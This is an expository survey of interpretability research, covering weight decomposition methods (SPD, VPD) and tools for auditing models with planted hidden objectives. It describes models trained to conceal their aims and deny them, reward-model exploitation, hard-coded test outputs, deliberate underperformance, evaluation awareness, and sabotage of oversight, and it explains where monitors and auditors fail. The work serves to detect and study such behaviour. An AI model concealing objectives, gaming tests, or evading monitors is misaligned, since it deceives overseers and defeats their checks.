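W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ.

Each piece measures how strongly the incoming activations point along an input direction v, then adds that multiple of an output direction u to the output. A matrix with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has about 2.4 million weights, while one piece takes only 3,840 numbers to describe. A matrix can be split into more pieces than it has rows or columns, so the method can also handle superposition.

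SPD also trains a predictor that gives each piece an importance *g* between 0 and 1 on each input. During training, the program sets the strength of each piece to

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. A piece with an importance of 0 can have any strength from zero to full, and the network should give the same output regardless. A penalty pushes the importances down, so the predictor learns to give a piece a high value only when the output depends on it.

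SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy models and in two harder ones. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) then adapted SPD to transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and found pieces of GPT-2 that correspond to concepts such as "golf" and "basketball".

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq and colleagues, introduces adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), which makes the removal test stricter. Random removals seldom include the most damaging combination, so VPD searches for the values of r that change the output most and trains the pieces to keep that change small. Suppose one piece raises a word's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Deleting both leaves the score unchanged, so a method that only tried deleting them together could label both unimportant. Deleting just one changes the score, so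 VPD should count both as important.

VPD also penalises pieces that are often important, because one rank-one piece can do two unrelated jobs. The penalty for a piece that is important *s* times is roughly s log₂(1 + s), which grows slightly faster than *s*. One piece that is important 1,000 times has a penalty of about 9,970, while two pieces that are important 500 times each have a combined penalty of about 8,970, so splitting the jobs lowers the penalty.

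### Ten thousand pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They excluded the table that converts between tokens and activations, which left 28 million weights in 24 matrices. They allowed for up to 38,912 pieces, but VPD used only about 10,000. On average, 205 of these were important at each token.

Each piece takes 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on its matrix, which allows a rough comparison of lengths.

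| | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| Original 24 matrices | 28 million |
| All 10,000 pieces | 15 to 38 million |
| Important pieces at one token | 0.3 to 0.8 million |

The decomposition may therefore be no shorter than the original weights. As with SAEs, what it clearly shortens is the description of each input. These figures also leave out the predictor, which has about 540 million weights according to the dimensions in the paper, eight times as many as the language model. The model can run without the predictor when all the pieces are on, but the predictor contains the rules for when each piece matters. Readers have to rely on labels and examples instead of the rules themselves.

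With only the important pieces on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. With all the pieces on, it did about as well as the original had after 82%. The remaining gap comes from a small difference between the sum of the pieces and the original weights. VPD stores this difference separately for each matrix.

Many pieces had recognisable roles. In one attention layer, one piece responded to the word "it" and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". These pieces generally spanned several heads, whereas researchers usually study attention one head at a time. Two of the pieces together directed attention to recent tokens, and removing their interaction destroyed this behaviour in every head that had shown it clearly, so the behaviour is better explained by the two pieces than by any single head.

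Those two pieces were important at nearly every token. In a discussion under *Linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, the forum post announcing the work, one of the researchers acknowledged that VPD would struggle to separate circuits in the same layer if they were all always in use.

### How the pieces compare with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders that replaced the same model's MLP layers. VPD predicted text better for a given number of active parts, even after adjusting for part size. However, VPD was trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer separately.

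When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD no longer clearly outperformed them. The best transcoders increased the prediction loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD. But those transcoders were trained on clean activations from the original model. When they received activations containing errors from earlier transcoders, the loss increased by about 3. VPD's results stayed within the same range in both settings, which suggests that its pieces depend less on the conditions they were trained under.

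To compare how coherent the parts were, the researchers showed a language model several passages that activated a part and one that did not, and asked it to find the one that did not. VPD pieces scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features and better than transcoder features trained on the final output. The researchers had first excluded importances below 0.1, which added noise but contributed little to the network's predictions.

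The evidence on splitting distinguishes VPD from transcoders more clearly. VPD always used 6,500 to 7,000 pieces, by a stricter count of active pieces, when the number available ranged from half to four times the usual amount. The number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary.

In another check, 57% of features in a small transcoder had more than one close match in a transcoder eight times larger, compared with 2.7% of pieces for the smallest and largest VPD runs. This result is weaker than it looks, because two VPD runs that differed only in their random starting points also produced rather different pieces. The average similarity between a piece's output direction and its best match in the other run was 0.48, just below the 0.5 that counted as a match in the splitting test. If many pieces have no match at all, few will have more than one. The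 steady number of pieces is still good evidence against splitting, but it doesn't show that VPD finds the same pieces each time. Bushnaq and colleagues think there may be many equally valid decompositions.

### Changing one piece by hand

If a piece has a clear role, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a piece that was active on the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They kept its reading direction and replaced its writing direction with the one for the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

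For comparison, they trained small additions to the same matrix using a standard method called LoRA. With ten training examples, LoRA had smaller side effects than the manual edit on the surrounding text but larger ones elsewhere. With 947 examples, both were smaller than the manual edit's. *Paper Summary*, by Goodfire, the company behind VPD, describes the edit's side effects as similarly low but acknowledges a performance gap.

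The researchers call the example cherry-picked because they looked for a task with pieces devoted to it. It still shows that someone can use a piece's role to choose a useful edit without training. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project that used the same pieces, found a similar benefit from being able to read them. Fine-tuning worked better when the project's author switched to the single piece that mentioned only German.

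### The lookup-table argument

A decomposition could meet all of APD's original requirements and still explain nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine one with a separate piece for every training input. Each piece reproduces the network's output on its own input and counts as unimportant on all others. One more piece, which is never important, makes the pieces sum to the original weights.

Every input now has a very short explanation. With a million inputs, naming the right piece takes only 20 bits. But the whole explanation is a table of a million answers, and someone could invent the pieces without looking inside the network. The table also can't be used to predict what the network will do on a new input.

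A network with one weight shows why the lookup table fails the removal test. Suppose the weight is 3, so the network multiplies its input by 3, and there are four training inputs. The lookup table has one piece with weight 3 for each input and a leftover piece with weight −9. The five weights add up to 3, as required, and each input's assigned piece gives the right answer by itself.

On the first input, however, the decomposition treats the other pieces as unimportant, so the test can keep or remove them in any combination. If it keeps the second piece and removes the other unimportant ones, the weight becomes 6 and the output doubles, so the decomposition fails. A single piece with weight 3 that is important on every input would pass. The same reasoning explains why VPD shouldn't split one general mechanism into many narrow copies.

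### When local explanations add up

The test also allows people to combine explanations of different inputs. Let S₁ be the pieces that matter on input x₁, and S₂ those that matter on x₂. Any piece that is only in S₂ is unimportant on x₁, so leaving it on shouldn't change the output there. If *f* is the network's output with a given set of pieces, then

f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ and S₂ together)

and the same holds for x₂. Someone could explain how a model closes brackets, then how it chooses pronouns, and put the two sets of pieces together. In the lookup table, combining the pieces for two inputs gives a weight of 6, which is wrong for both.

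The difference also matters for circuits. The original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 in "The princess lost her crown". Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the pieces behind this prediction with and without the search for harmful removals.

| Probability of "her" | Found without the search | Found with the search |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces kept | 6 | 150 |
| Only these pieces on | 0.895 | 1.000 |
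| Other pieces at harmful strengths | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six-piece explanation is easy to follow. Some pieces carry information about gender forward from "princess", and others respond to the verb "lost". But the six pieces alone give the answer a higher probability than the full model does, much as pruning can produce circuits that outperform the original network. They are enough to produce the answer, but they leave out the parts of the model that favour other words.

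The 150-piece explanation is more reliable, but the researchers interpreted only its main paths. They also tested it with four steps of search, so a longer search might break it. For "The prince lost his crown", they found 160 pieces, 95 of which also appeared at the same positions in the princess example. A combined account of both sentences would therefore have 215 pieces instead of 310.

Even then, combining two sets of pieces doesn't combine everything a reader has learned about them. The connections in these graphs measure how strongly one piece affects another on a particular prompt, and the same pieces may interact differently on other prompts. A reader also can't calculate the model's output from the graph. The removal test helps identify which pieces belong in the combined explanation, but people still have to work out how those pieces behave together.

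### How well the pieces pass the test

VPD's pieces only partly meet the condition that lets local explanations be combined. Bushnaq and colleagues used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical, to measure how far the predictions moved from the original ones as the search got more steps to find harmful removals.

| Search steps | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|
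| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the altered model is much worse than this uniform model, because it gives almost no probability to tokens that are likely under the original. All the removals involve pieces that the predictor had rated as at least partly unimportant.

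The pieces don't need to withstand every possible combination of removals, though. Suppose 1,000 inactive pieces each add a small error of 0.01, half of them positive and half negative. The errors cancel in normal use, but a search could remove every negative one and leave a total error of 5. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want such an unlikely combination to make all 1,000 pieces count as important, so they make the search use the same removals on all 128 passages in a test batch. This makes it harder to exploit the noise on one input. The large divergences occurred even with this restriction.

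The researchers suggest, as a practical standard, that the pieces should withstand any removals people are likely to make when studying or editing the model. They don't know how resistant the pieces must be to meet this standard, or whether their decomposition is resistant enough to let them combine local explanations into an account of the whole network. They think much better resistance is possible.

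### Grouping pieces into components

One mechanism may need several pieces, often in different matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore developed a way to group pieces that tend to be important together. It minimises

Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ),

where *k* is the number of components, sᵢ is how often component *i* is used, and rᵢ is the number of pieces in it. The first term is the cost of naming a component from the full list. The second is the cost of describing what it contains, and the setting α determines how much that cost counts.

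Suppose two pieces are each used 100 times, 50 of them together, in a list of 10,000. Keeping them separate gives 200 uses of a one-piece component, while merging them gives 150 uses of a two-piece component.

| | Cost if separate | Cost if merged |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 2,858 | 2,293 |
| α = 10 | 4,658 | 4,993 |

With α at 1, merging components carries a smaller penalty, so the method produces fewer, larger ones. With α at 10, it keeps them separate. A low α suits someone who already knows the list of components and wants a short account of many inputs, while a high α suits someone who has to read the contents of every component used on a single input. As with an SAE's dictionary, the formula leaves out the one-time effort of learning the list.

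In this formula, a single number, α, sets the balance between many simple parts and few complex ones. The formula doesn't determine the right value for α, which depends on how much effort readers need to understand a larger component, and nobody has measured that here. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune α carefully, and they seldom used the grouped components because single pieces were already fairly easy to interpret. Their method also misses pieces that work together at different positions in a text, as attention often requires.

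Some evidence supports grouping pieces that are used together. Mayner, in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, compared ten ways to measure which pieces belong together. On toy models, grouping by joint use recovered the known groups almost perfectly, while most of the alternatives did little better than chance. On the 67-million-weight model, it also worked better than the alternatives and damaged predictions the least at 1,024 groups. That experiment tested how well the groups preserved the model's behaviour, not whether readers understood them.

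### Short weights and short computations

VPD limits the number of active parts and the complexity of each part, but it doesn't penalize complex interactions between them. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a short description of the weights in use is "merely a proxy" for a short description of the computation. The network applies nonlinear functions between the matrices, and their effect depends on all their inputs together. Two hundred simple pieces could therefore interact in ways that take far longer to describe than the pieces themselves.

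Early measurements suggest that the interactions are simpler than they could be, but the researchers call this evidence far from definitive. They also have no general measure of how computationally simple a piece is. Rank is only a rough guide, so they needed an extra penalty on pieces that perform two functions.

### From a small model to larger ones

VPD's results are good evidence that the weights of a working language model contain simple pieces with recognisable roles, and that a small share of these pieces accounts for much of the model's behaviour on each token. The results don't explain the model as a whole, since Bushnaq and colleagues studied only a few behaviours. It is also unclear whether the method works on larger models. The announcement post calls the approach "more-or-less ready" for models people care about, but an outside test gives reason to doubt this.

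*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied VPD to one matrix in each of three models and compared it with the paper's own method, ASPD. A language model again tried to spot the passage that didn't belong, and random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The researchers also removed pieces to change a chosen feature and compared the precision of the effect with that of removing random pieces. A ratio of 1 means no better than random.

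| | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd passage found, VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Odd passage found, ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Precision of removal, VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Precision of removal, ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

The developers of a competing method ran this test, and better settings might have helped VPD, which needs a lot of tuning. Decomposing one matrix is also different from decomposing all of them together. But the results on the two larger models are close to chance, even with a stricter threshold for importance.

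ASPD links each piece of a matrix to a feature in the activations and trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's immediate output. This makes the pieces easier to label, but Cao and colleagues left out VPD's removal test after finding that its training objectives had mixed or negative effects. Their method therefore lacks that test's safeguard against lookup tables, and good labels alone can't show that explanations of separate inputs will combine into an explanation of the whole network.

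Another obstacle is that decomposing large models takes "vast compute", according to Vigouroux and Sharkey in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. They propose finding only the pieces used on chosen inputs and leaving the rest of the weights in a catch-all component. They used this method to extract a part of a small language model that handles only CSS, the code that controls how web pages look. Restricting the inputs brings back a limitation of circuit research, because any mechanism that none of the chosen inputs uses stays unexplained in the catch-all.

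## Finding planted misbehaviour with parts, probes and written explanations

Researchers want to find out which tools can detect misaligned behaviour when nobody knows which inputs reveal it. To test this, they train a model to misbehave, keep the details secret, and ask other people or AI agents to work out what is wrong with it.

Finding misbehaviour can mean either detection or discovery. In *detection*, someone has already described the behaviour, such as a user asking for help with a weapon, and wants to recognise it whenever it occurs. In *discovery*, nobody has told the investigator what to look for, and a tool that is excellent at detection can be useless.

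### Four teams and a hidden objective

The best-known game of this kind comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a language model on documents about errors in reward models, programs that score answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors and to hide this aim when asked about it. The model tended to give answers that reward models supposedly favour, even when those answers served the user badly.

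Four teams who knew nothing about the training looked for the problem, and three found it. Those three could inspect the model's weights and search its training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. Access to the data was a large advantage, because it contained the documents about reward models. The successful teams used SAE features alongside data searches and unusual prompts, so we can't tell from the game how much the features contributed by themselves.

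Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, mention another game in which auditors who could only prompt the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed on tests. They also point out that people on human teams can't play again after learning the answer.

### Fifty-six models that rarely confess

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat the same search with different tools. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. For example, one version favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

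The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then used two kinds of further training to stop the models from confessing to the behaviour. One had the model imitate answers that didn't confess, and the other, called KTO, also penalised confessions. Combining the behaviours, planting methods and kinds of further training gave 56 models.

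The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. Each tool had 16 runs on each model, or 896 in all.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
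| User sampling, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools, with the agent's own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text outside any conversation. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In prefilling, the first words of its answer are chosen for it. These tools helped the agent a great deal when a second language model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the outputs together, but they made no difference when the agent had to think of prompts itself. Petri, an automated auditor, turns short instructions into long test conversations, and the agent could read the 50 conversations that Petri rated most worrying.

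The three best tools don't explain the target at all. They only collect more varied samples of what it writes.

### Lists of features and single directions

Five other tools read or changed the target's activations. The SAE tool took 50 general-purpose prompts and listed the labels of the 50 most active features at every token. If the prompts averaged 20 tokens, that would be 50,000 labels. A language model then discarded the tokens whose labels had no common theme.

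Even after this filtering, SAEs offered little benefit on any type of model. The most useful of the five tools were activation oracles and one of the two steering vectors. Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to push its output a certain way. The more useful one came from comparing openings that prompted a confession with ordinary openings. Activation oracles and this steering vector each beat plain chat on eight of the 14 behaviours.

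The least successful tool in the benchmark was also a single direction, so working with one part instead of thousands helped in one case and hurt in the other. Sheshadri and colleagues intended this direction to make the targets more honest, but the targets often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

The target's training mattered at least as much as the choice of tool. On models that learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, the agent's success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9% with the five activation tools, or about 51% if the honesty vector is excluded. Text completion with generated prompts reached 86.6% on the same models. On models with KTO training, the agent's success rate was between three and four percentage points lower with the activation tools than with chat alone. The hardest models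 had learned from conversations and then had KTO training, and no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points on these models.

### From a label to a hypothesis

SAE features did help in one case. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when users brought up specific legislation. On one version of the model, the agent identified this in one run out of 16 with chat alone. With the SAE tool, it saw features about AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in eight runs. However, it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two prompting tools.

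In another case, the agent missed a clue in the features. The target had learned to pass impossible programming tests by hard-coding the expected outputs. The SAE tool returned a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Anyone who already suspected hard-coding would have recognised the clue. Sheshadri and colleagues say that it is easy to check a hypothesis against evidence but hard to think of the right one. In the additive-model experiments, one data scientist likewise saw the strange jump at age 38 but decided it made sense.

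A longer list can also draw attention away from better leads. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. They found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but they found a bias about animal welfare less often, in 37 runs compared with 60.

SAEs may help a better investigator more than these results show. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap between surfacing evidence and using it may narrow as agents become more capable. The results were also limited by the prompts, because one planted behaviour appears only when the target believes it is producing synthetic data, and fifty general prompts would probably never activate the relevant features.

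### One probe against a dictionary

For detection, the simplest alternative to a dictionary is a linear probe. Given activations *h*, it calculates

score = w · h + b

and flags the input if the score is high enough. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples. A probe on 4,096 activations is a single part with 4,096 weights, and nobody has to read them. An SAE-based probe applies the same calculation to feature strengths, often to only a few features, so a person can see which labelled concepts the decision depends on.

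In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAE-based probes with ordinary linear probes for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They tested the probes on prompts of a different kind from the training examples. This is close to what a developer needs, because people who misuse a model won't all phrase their requests like the examples. The SAE-based probes did worse than the linear probes, which also took little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

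Earlier evidence was less one-sided. In 2024, Anthropic researchers writing on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's interpretability site, trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. Classifiers built on features could compete with those built on raw activations, but only if the researchers attended to several details of the setup. They called raw activations a strong baseline that may be preferable when accuracy matters most.

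A probe trained on SAE features may do worse than one trained on raw activations because the SAE discards part of the activations, and the probe can't recover what is gone. The SAE also learns its features without information about what the developer wants to detect. A concept like harmful intent may be scattered over many narrow features, or its main feature may have unstated exceptions. A probe on raw activations can learn whatever direction separates the labelled examples, whether or not an SAE feature matches it.

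Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In the discussion of *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a forum post about a similar comparison, one participant argued that the results don't matter much to someone who wants SAEs only for unsupervised discovery, but still counted them against SAEs, having hoped for broader uses. Another objected that using the same layer for every task was unfair, since a concept might need only a few features at some other layer. Choosing the best layer for each task would be fairer but would require labelled examples.

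The probe's main limitation is that it needs labels. In AuditBench, for example, someone could build a good probe for hostility to AI regulation only after suspecting it. But for a behaviour that developers can already describe, the evidence suggests that a probe works better than a dictionary of readable features, even though the probe is a single direction that nobody can read.

### Ten features out of 2.1 million

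A large dictionary has done better at explaining why a known behaviour occurs, a task that lies between detection and discovery. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) describe how GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, behaved after training on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

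Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used an SAE with 2.1 million features to find out what the training had changed. They ran 44 test prompts through the original and fine-tuned models, ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased, and kept 1,000 candidates. They then steered the original model with each candidate and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making the answers incoherent. Turning the same features down in the misaligned models reduced the misalignment.

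The most influential of the ten features represents what the researchers call a toxic persona. It was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. They could distinguish these models from the aligned ones by how much the activation of the most relevant features increased on a single prompt. The toxic persona feature sometimes let them detect misalignment before their tests of the model's answers did, so it might work as an early warning. Some evidence of such a persona also comes from outside the SAE, as reasoning models rewarded for bad answers sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT" in their written reasoning.

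*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Misaligned training strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, and single-feature steering could also bring misaligned models back almost to their normal rate of misaligned answers. The researchers searched a million web documents for the origins of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

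This success fits each route only partly. The explanation had only ten parts, and nobody needed to read 2.1 million labels, but the researchers needed the large dictionary to choose those parts from. They also needed a graded behaviour, prompts that brought it out, and a copy of the model from before it went wrong. Someone with the same materials could subtract one set of average activations from the other and get a single direction without the dictionary. The dictionary adds texts that activate each feature, which let people recognise a villainous character.

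The repair didn't depend on the features either. Another 200 harmless training examples removed the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code.

### Explanations in ordinary language

Some newer tools describe a model's activations in sentences instead of breaking them into parts. *LatentQA* introduced a way to train a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations, and the activation oracles in AuditBench work on the same principle. According to *Activation Oracles* (2025), oracles trained only on simple tasks could recover information that fine-tuned models used in their answers but had learned to deny having, even though it appeared nowhere in the input text. The oracles matched or beat the best prompting methods on two of three tasks.

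Training an oracle requires questions whose answers researchers already know, and the most interesting contents of an activation are the ones they don't know. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) avoid this problem. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If *h* is the activation and *ĥ* the reconstruction, training reduces the average of

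‖h − ĥ‖².

The program can't adjust a text description gradually, as it would a number, so it samples several descriptions and rewards the ones that lead to better reconstructions. An SAE similarly passes an activation through a short list of features, but an NLA can use any words.

The formula doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a shorter account for general readers, explains that they are judged by reconstruction because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so there are no correct descriptions to compare them with. The two copies could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both on summaries written by another model, then penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style.

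The finished NLAs explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. At 70%, a typical reconstruction error is still more than half as large as the activation's typical distance from the average. A description might also score well while giving readers little new information, because the reconstructor starts as a copy of the model's early layers and could rebuild the activation from a correct guess at the original text. Some descriptions do go beyond the text, for example by mentioning a user's occupation that it only implies.

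To test whether a description reflected something the model used, the researchers took a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was preparing to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house".

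### How the readers go wrong

NLAs invent details. Given a text about a historical dynasty, a description may name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the specifics are false, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens, so they read for repeated themes. This is sensible, but a detail that matters for only one token could look exactly like an invention.

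Oracles have a different weakness. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can acquire blind spots for particular concepts, based on tests with models that had learned to keep a secret word. When an oracle doesn't mention a concept, the concept may therefore be absent from the activation, or the oracle may have stopped reporting it.

Errors like these are hard to notice because the explanations come from a large network. If the NLA targets a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, the verbalizer and reconstructor together have about 1.7 times as many layers as the model they explain. The explanation counts as short only because its length excludes these two networks. VPD's predictor raised the same difficulty, but people can at least inspect and delete the pieces it selects, which they can't do with a sentence from the NLA.

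In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, Feng (2026) trains a language model to write example texts that strongly activate a given direction. This makes the output easier to check, because anyone can run a text through the original model and measure how closely its activations match. Examples from the version trained for Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, matched unseen activations better than an NLA did, and they activated 89% of SAE features not used in training. The method also recovered the hidden outputs of planted backdoors more often than a search through existing text did.

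The check confirms that a text activates the direction, but people still have to decide which property of the text activates it. A passage about a king's coronation might activate a feature for royalty, ceremonies or the past tense. Feng's examples identified the concepts behind steering vectors about as well as NLA descriptions did, so using examples that can be checked seems to sacrifice little accuracy.

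NLAs have one strong result on the discovery task. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave them to AI agents investigating the model from the four-team game. These agents found the root cause more often than agents with baseline tools. They could do so without seeing the training data that had caused the problem, although access to that data was the biggest advantage the successful human teams had. Because the result comes from a single model with planted misbehaviour, it is weaker evidence about discovery in general than results from AuditBench's 56 models.

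### What changes when AI does the reading

A person who spent a minute on each of 2.1 million features would need about 17 years of full-time work, but *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes an open-source system in which language models write and score the labels. This strengthens the case for many simple parts, because an AI reader may be able to learn a large dictionary easily.

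But reading the features was only one obstacle. In AuditBench, one AI had already labelled them and another had filtered them, yet the agent still didn't know which to pursue.

Examining more parts also produces more coincidences. Suppose each of 2.1 million features has a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeming related to a behaviour by accident. About 2,100 unrelated features would look relevant, twice as many as the candidates Wang and colleagues kept. Ranking alone therefore couldn't have established that the toxic persona feature mattered. The result is convincing because they also steered the feature in both directions and found it in many models.

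Neuroscientists have made this mistake. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has a similar problem. Probes and even causal tests can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, as SAEs did in Heap and colleagues' experiments. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues recommend testing each finding against a definite alternative hypothesis. An AI reader could run those tests as well as read the labels, and running the tests may prove more valuable.

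Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, proposes training a system on a large collection of experiments on one model, so that it can answer questions such as whether the model has an objective it wouldn't disclose. The system would also turn the question into a testable criterion and produce data that meet it. This is a plan from the research organisation Transluce, with no results yet. If it works, the person asking might never see any of the model's parts, and their understanding would depend on how far they could trust the system and check its evidence.

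### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it was moving away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes that aim as decomposing models into interpretable components and working out how they interact. The team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

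Some of the reasons are developers' urgent needs. Developers have often relied on reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example, along with OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to these incidents.

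Another reason is that translating activations into text is proving tractable, while a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translation tools in production, though Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. Members of the same team are also working on more selective methods. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) look only for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, including ones that never reach its output.

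Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, argues for choosing problems by how much they matter to making advanced AI go well, and says this approach has already shown more promise. Its motivating example is Anthropic's use of steering to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from treating a safety test as a test.

After years of work on complete explanation, two leading teams have now judged that partial tools are a better use of their effort. This is evidence that complete explanation is difficult. It is weaker evidence that it is impossible, because an urgent need for monitors would justify the change even if the older programme were progressing steadily. Monitors also have a narrower use, since they can catch misbehaviour as it happens, but the lack of an alarm doesn't establish that a behaviour is absent (see the next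 section).

### Planted and natural behaviour

Some of the success at finding planted behaviour comes from how researchers plant it. Text completion worked best on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, probably because a model continuing raw text tends to produce text like its training documents. In one case of user sampling, a model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed that it had learned to favour Anthropic employees. A behaviour that arises by accident in ordinary training would not have 40,000 training documents describing it.

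Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem for tools that read activations. Narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of what a network represents. Natural misbehaviour may be more diffuse, which would leave less signal for a ranking like the one that found the persona features. Wang and colleagues' comparisons give some reason for caution, because training on synthetic bad advice made models broadly malicious, but learning to cheat on real coding tasks did not. The models that learned to cheat did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

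The tests also favour the investigator. Every AuditBench model has a fault that can be described in a sentence or two, and the agent can be wrong nine times out of ten and still succeed. Someone auditing a new commercial model doesn't know whether there is anything to find and has nobody to check the answers. The planted cases may be harder in one respect, because researchers trained these models specifically not to confess, while a natural fault might not be concealed at all.

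Natural cases with a confirmed answer are rare, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe one. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another foreign language to prompts written entirely in English. NLA descriptions mentioned the foreign language well before the model switched to it, and suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native speaker. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts translated into English whose responses were still in the original language. The explanation was short and came from an opaque reader, but people could verify it without trusting that reader. However, the symptom was already visible to anyone who saw the replies.

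Detecting evaluation awareness is closer to discovering something hidden. The NLAs indicated that Opus 4.6 sometimes represented a conversation as a test without writing this in its output. There is no known answer to check this against, so the researchers tested whether the signal changed as expected. It appeared more often in test conversations than in real use, and it declined when they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. These checks support the measurement in general, but they can't confirm the reading for any single conversation.

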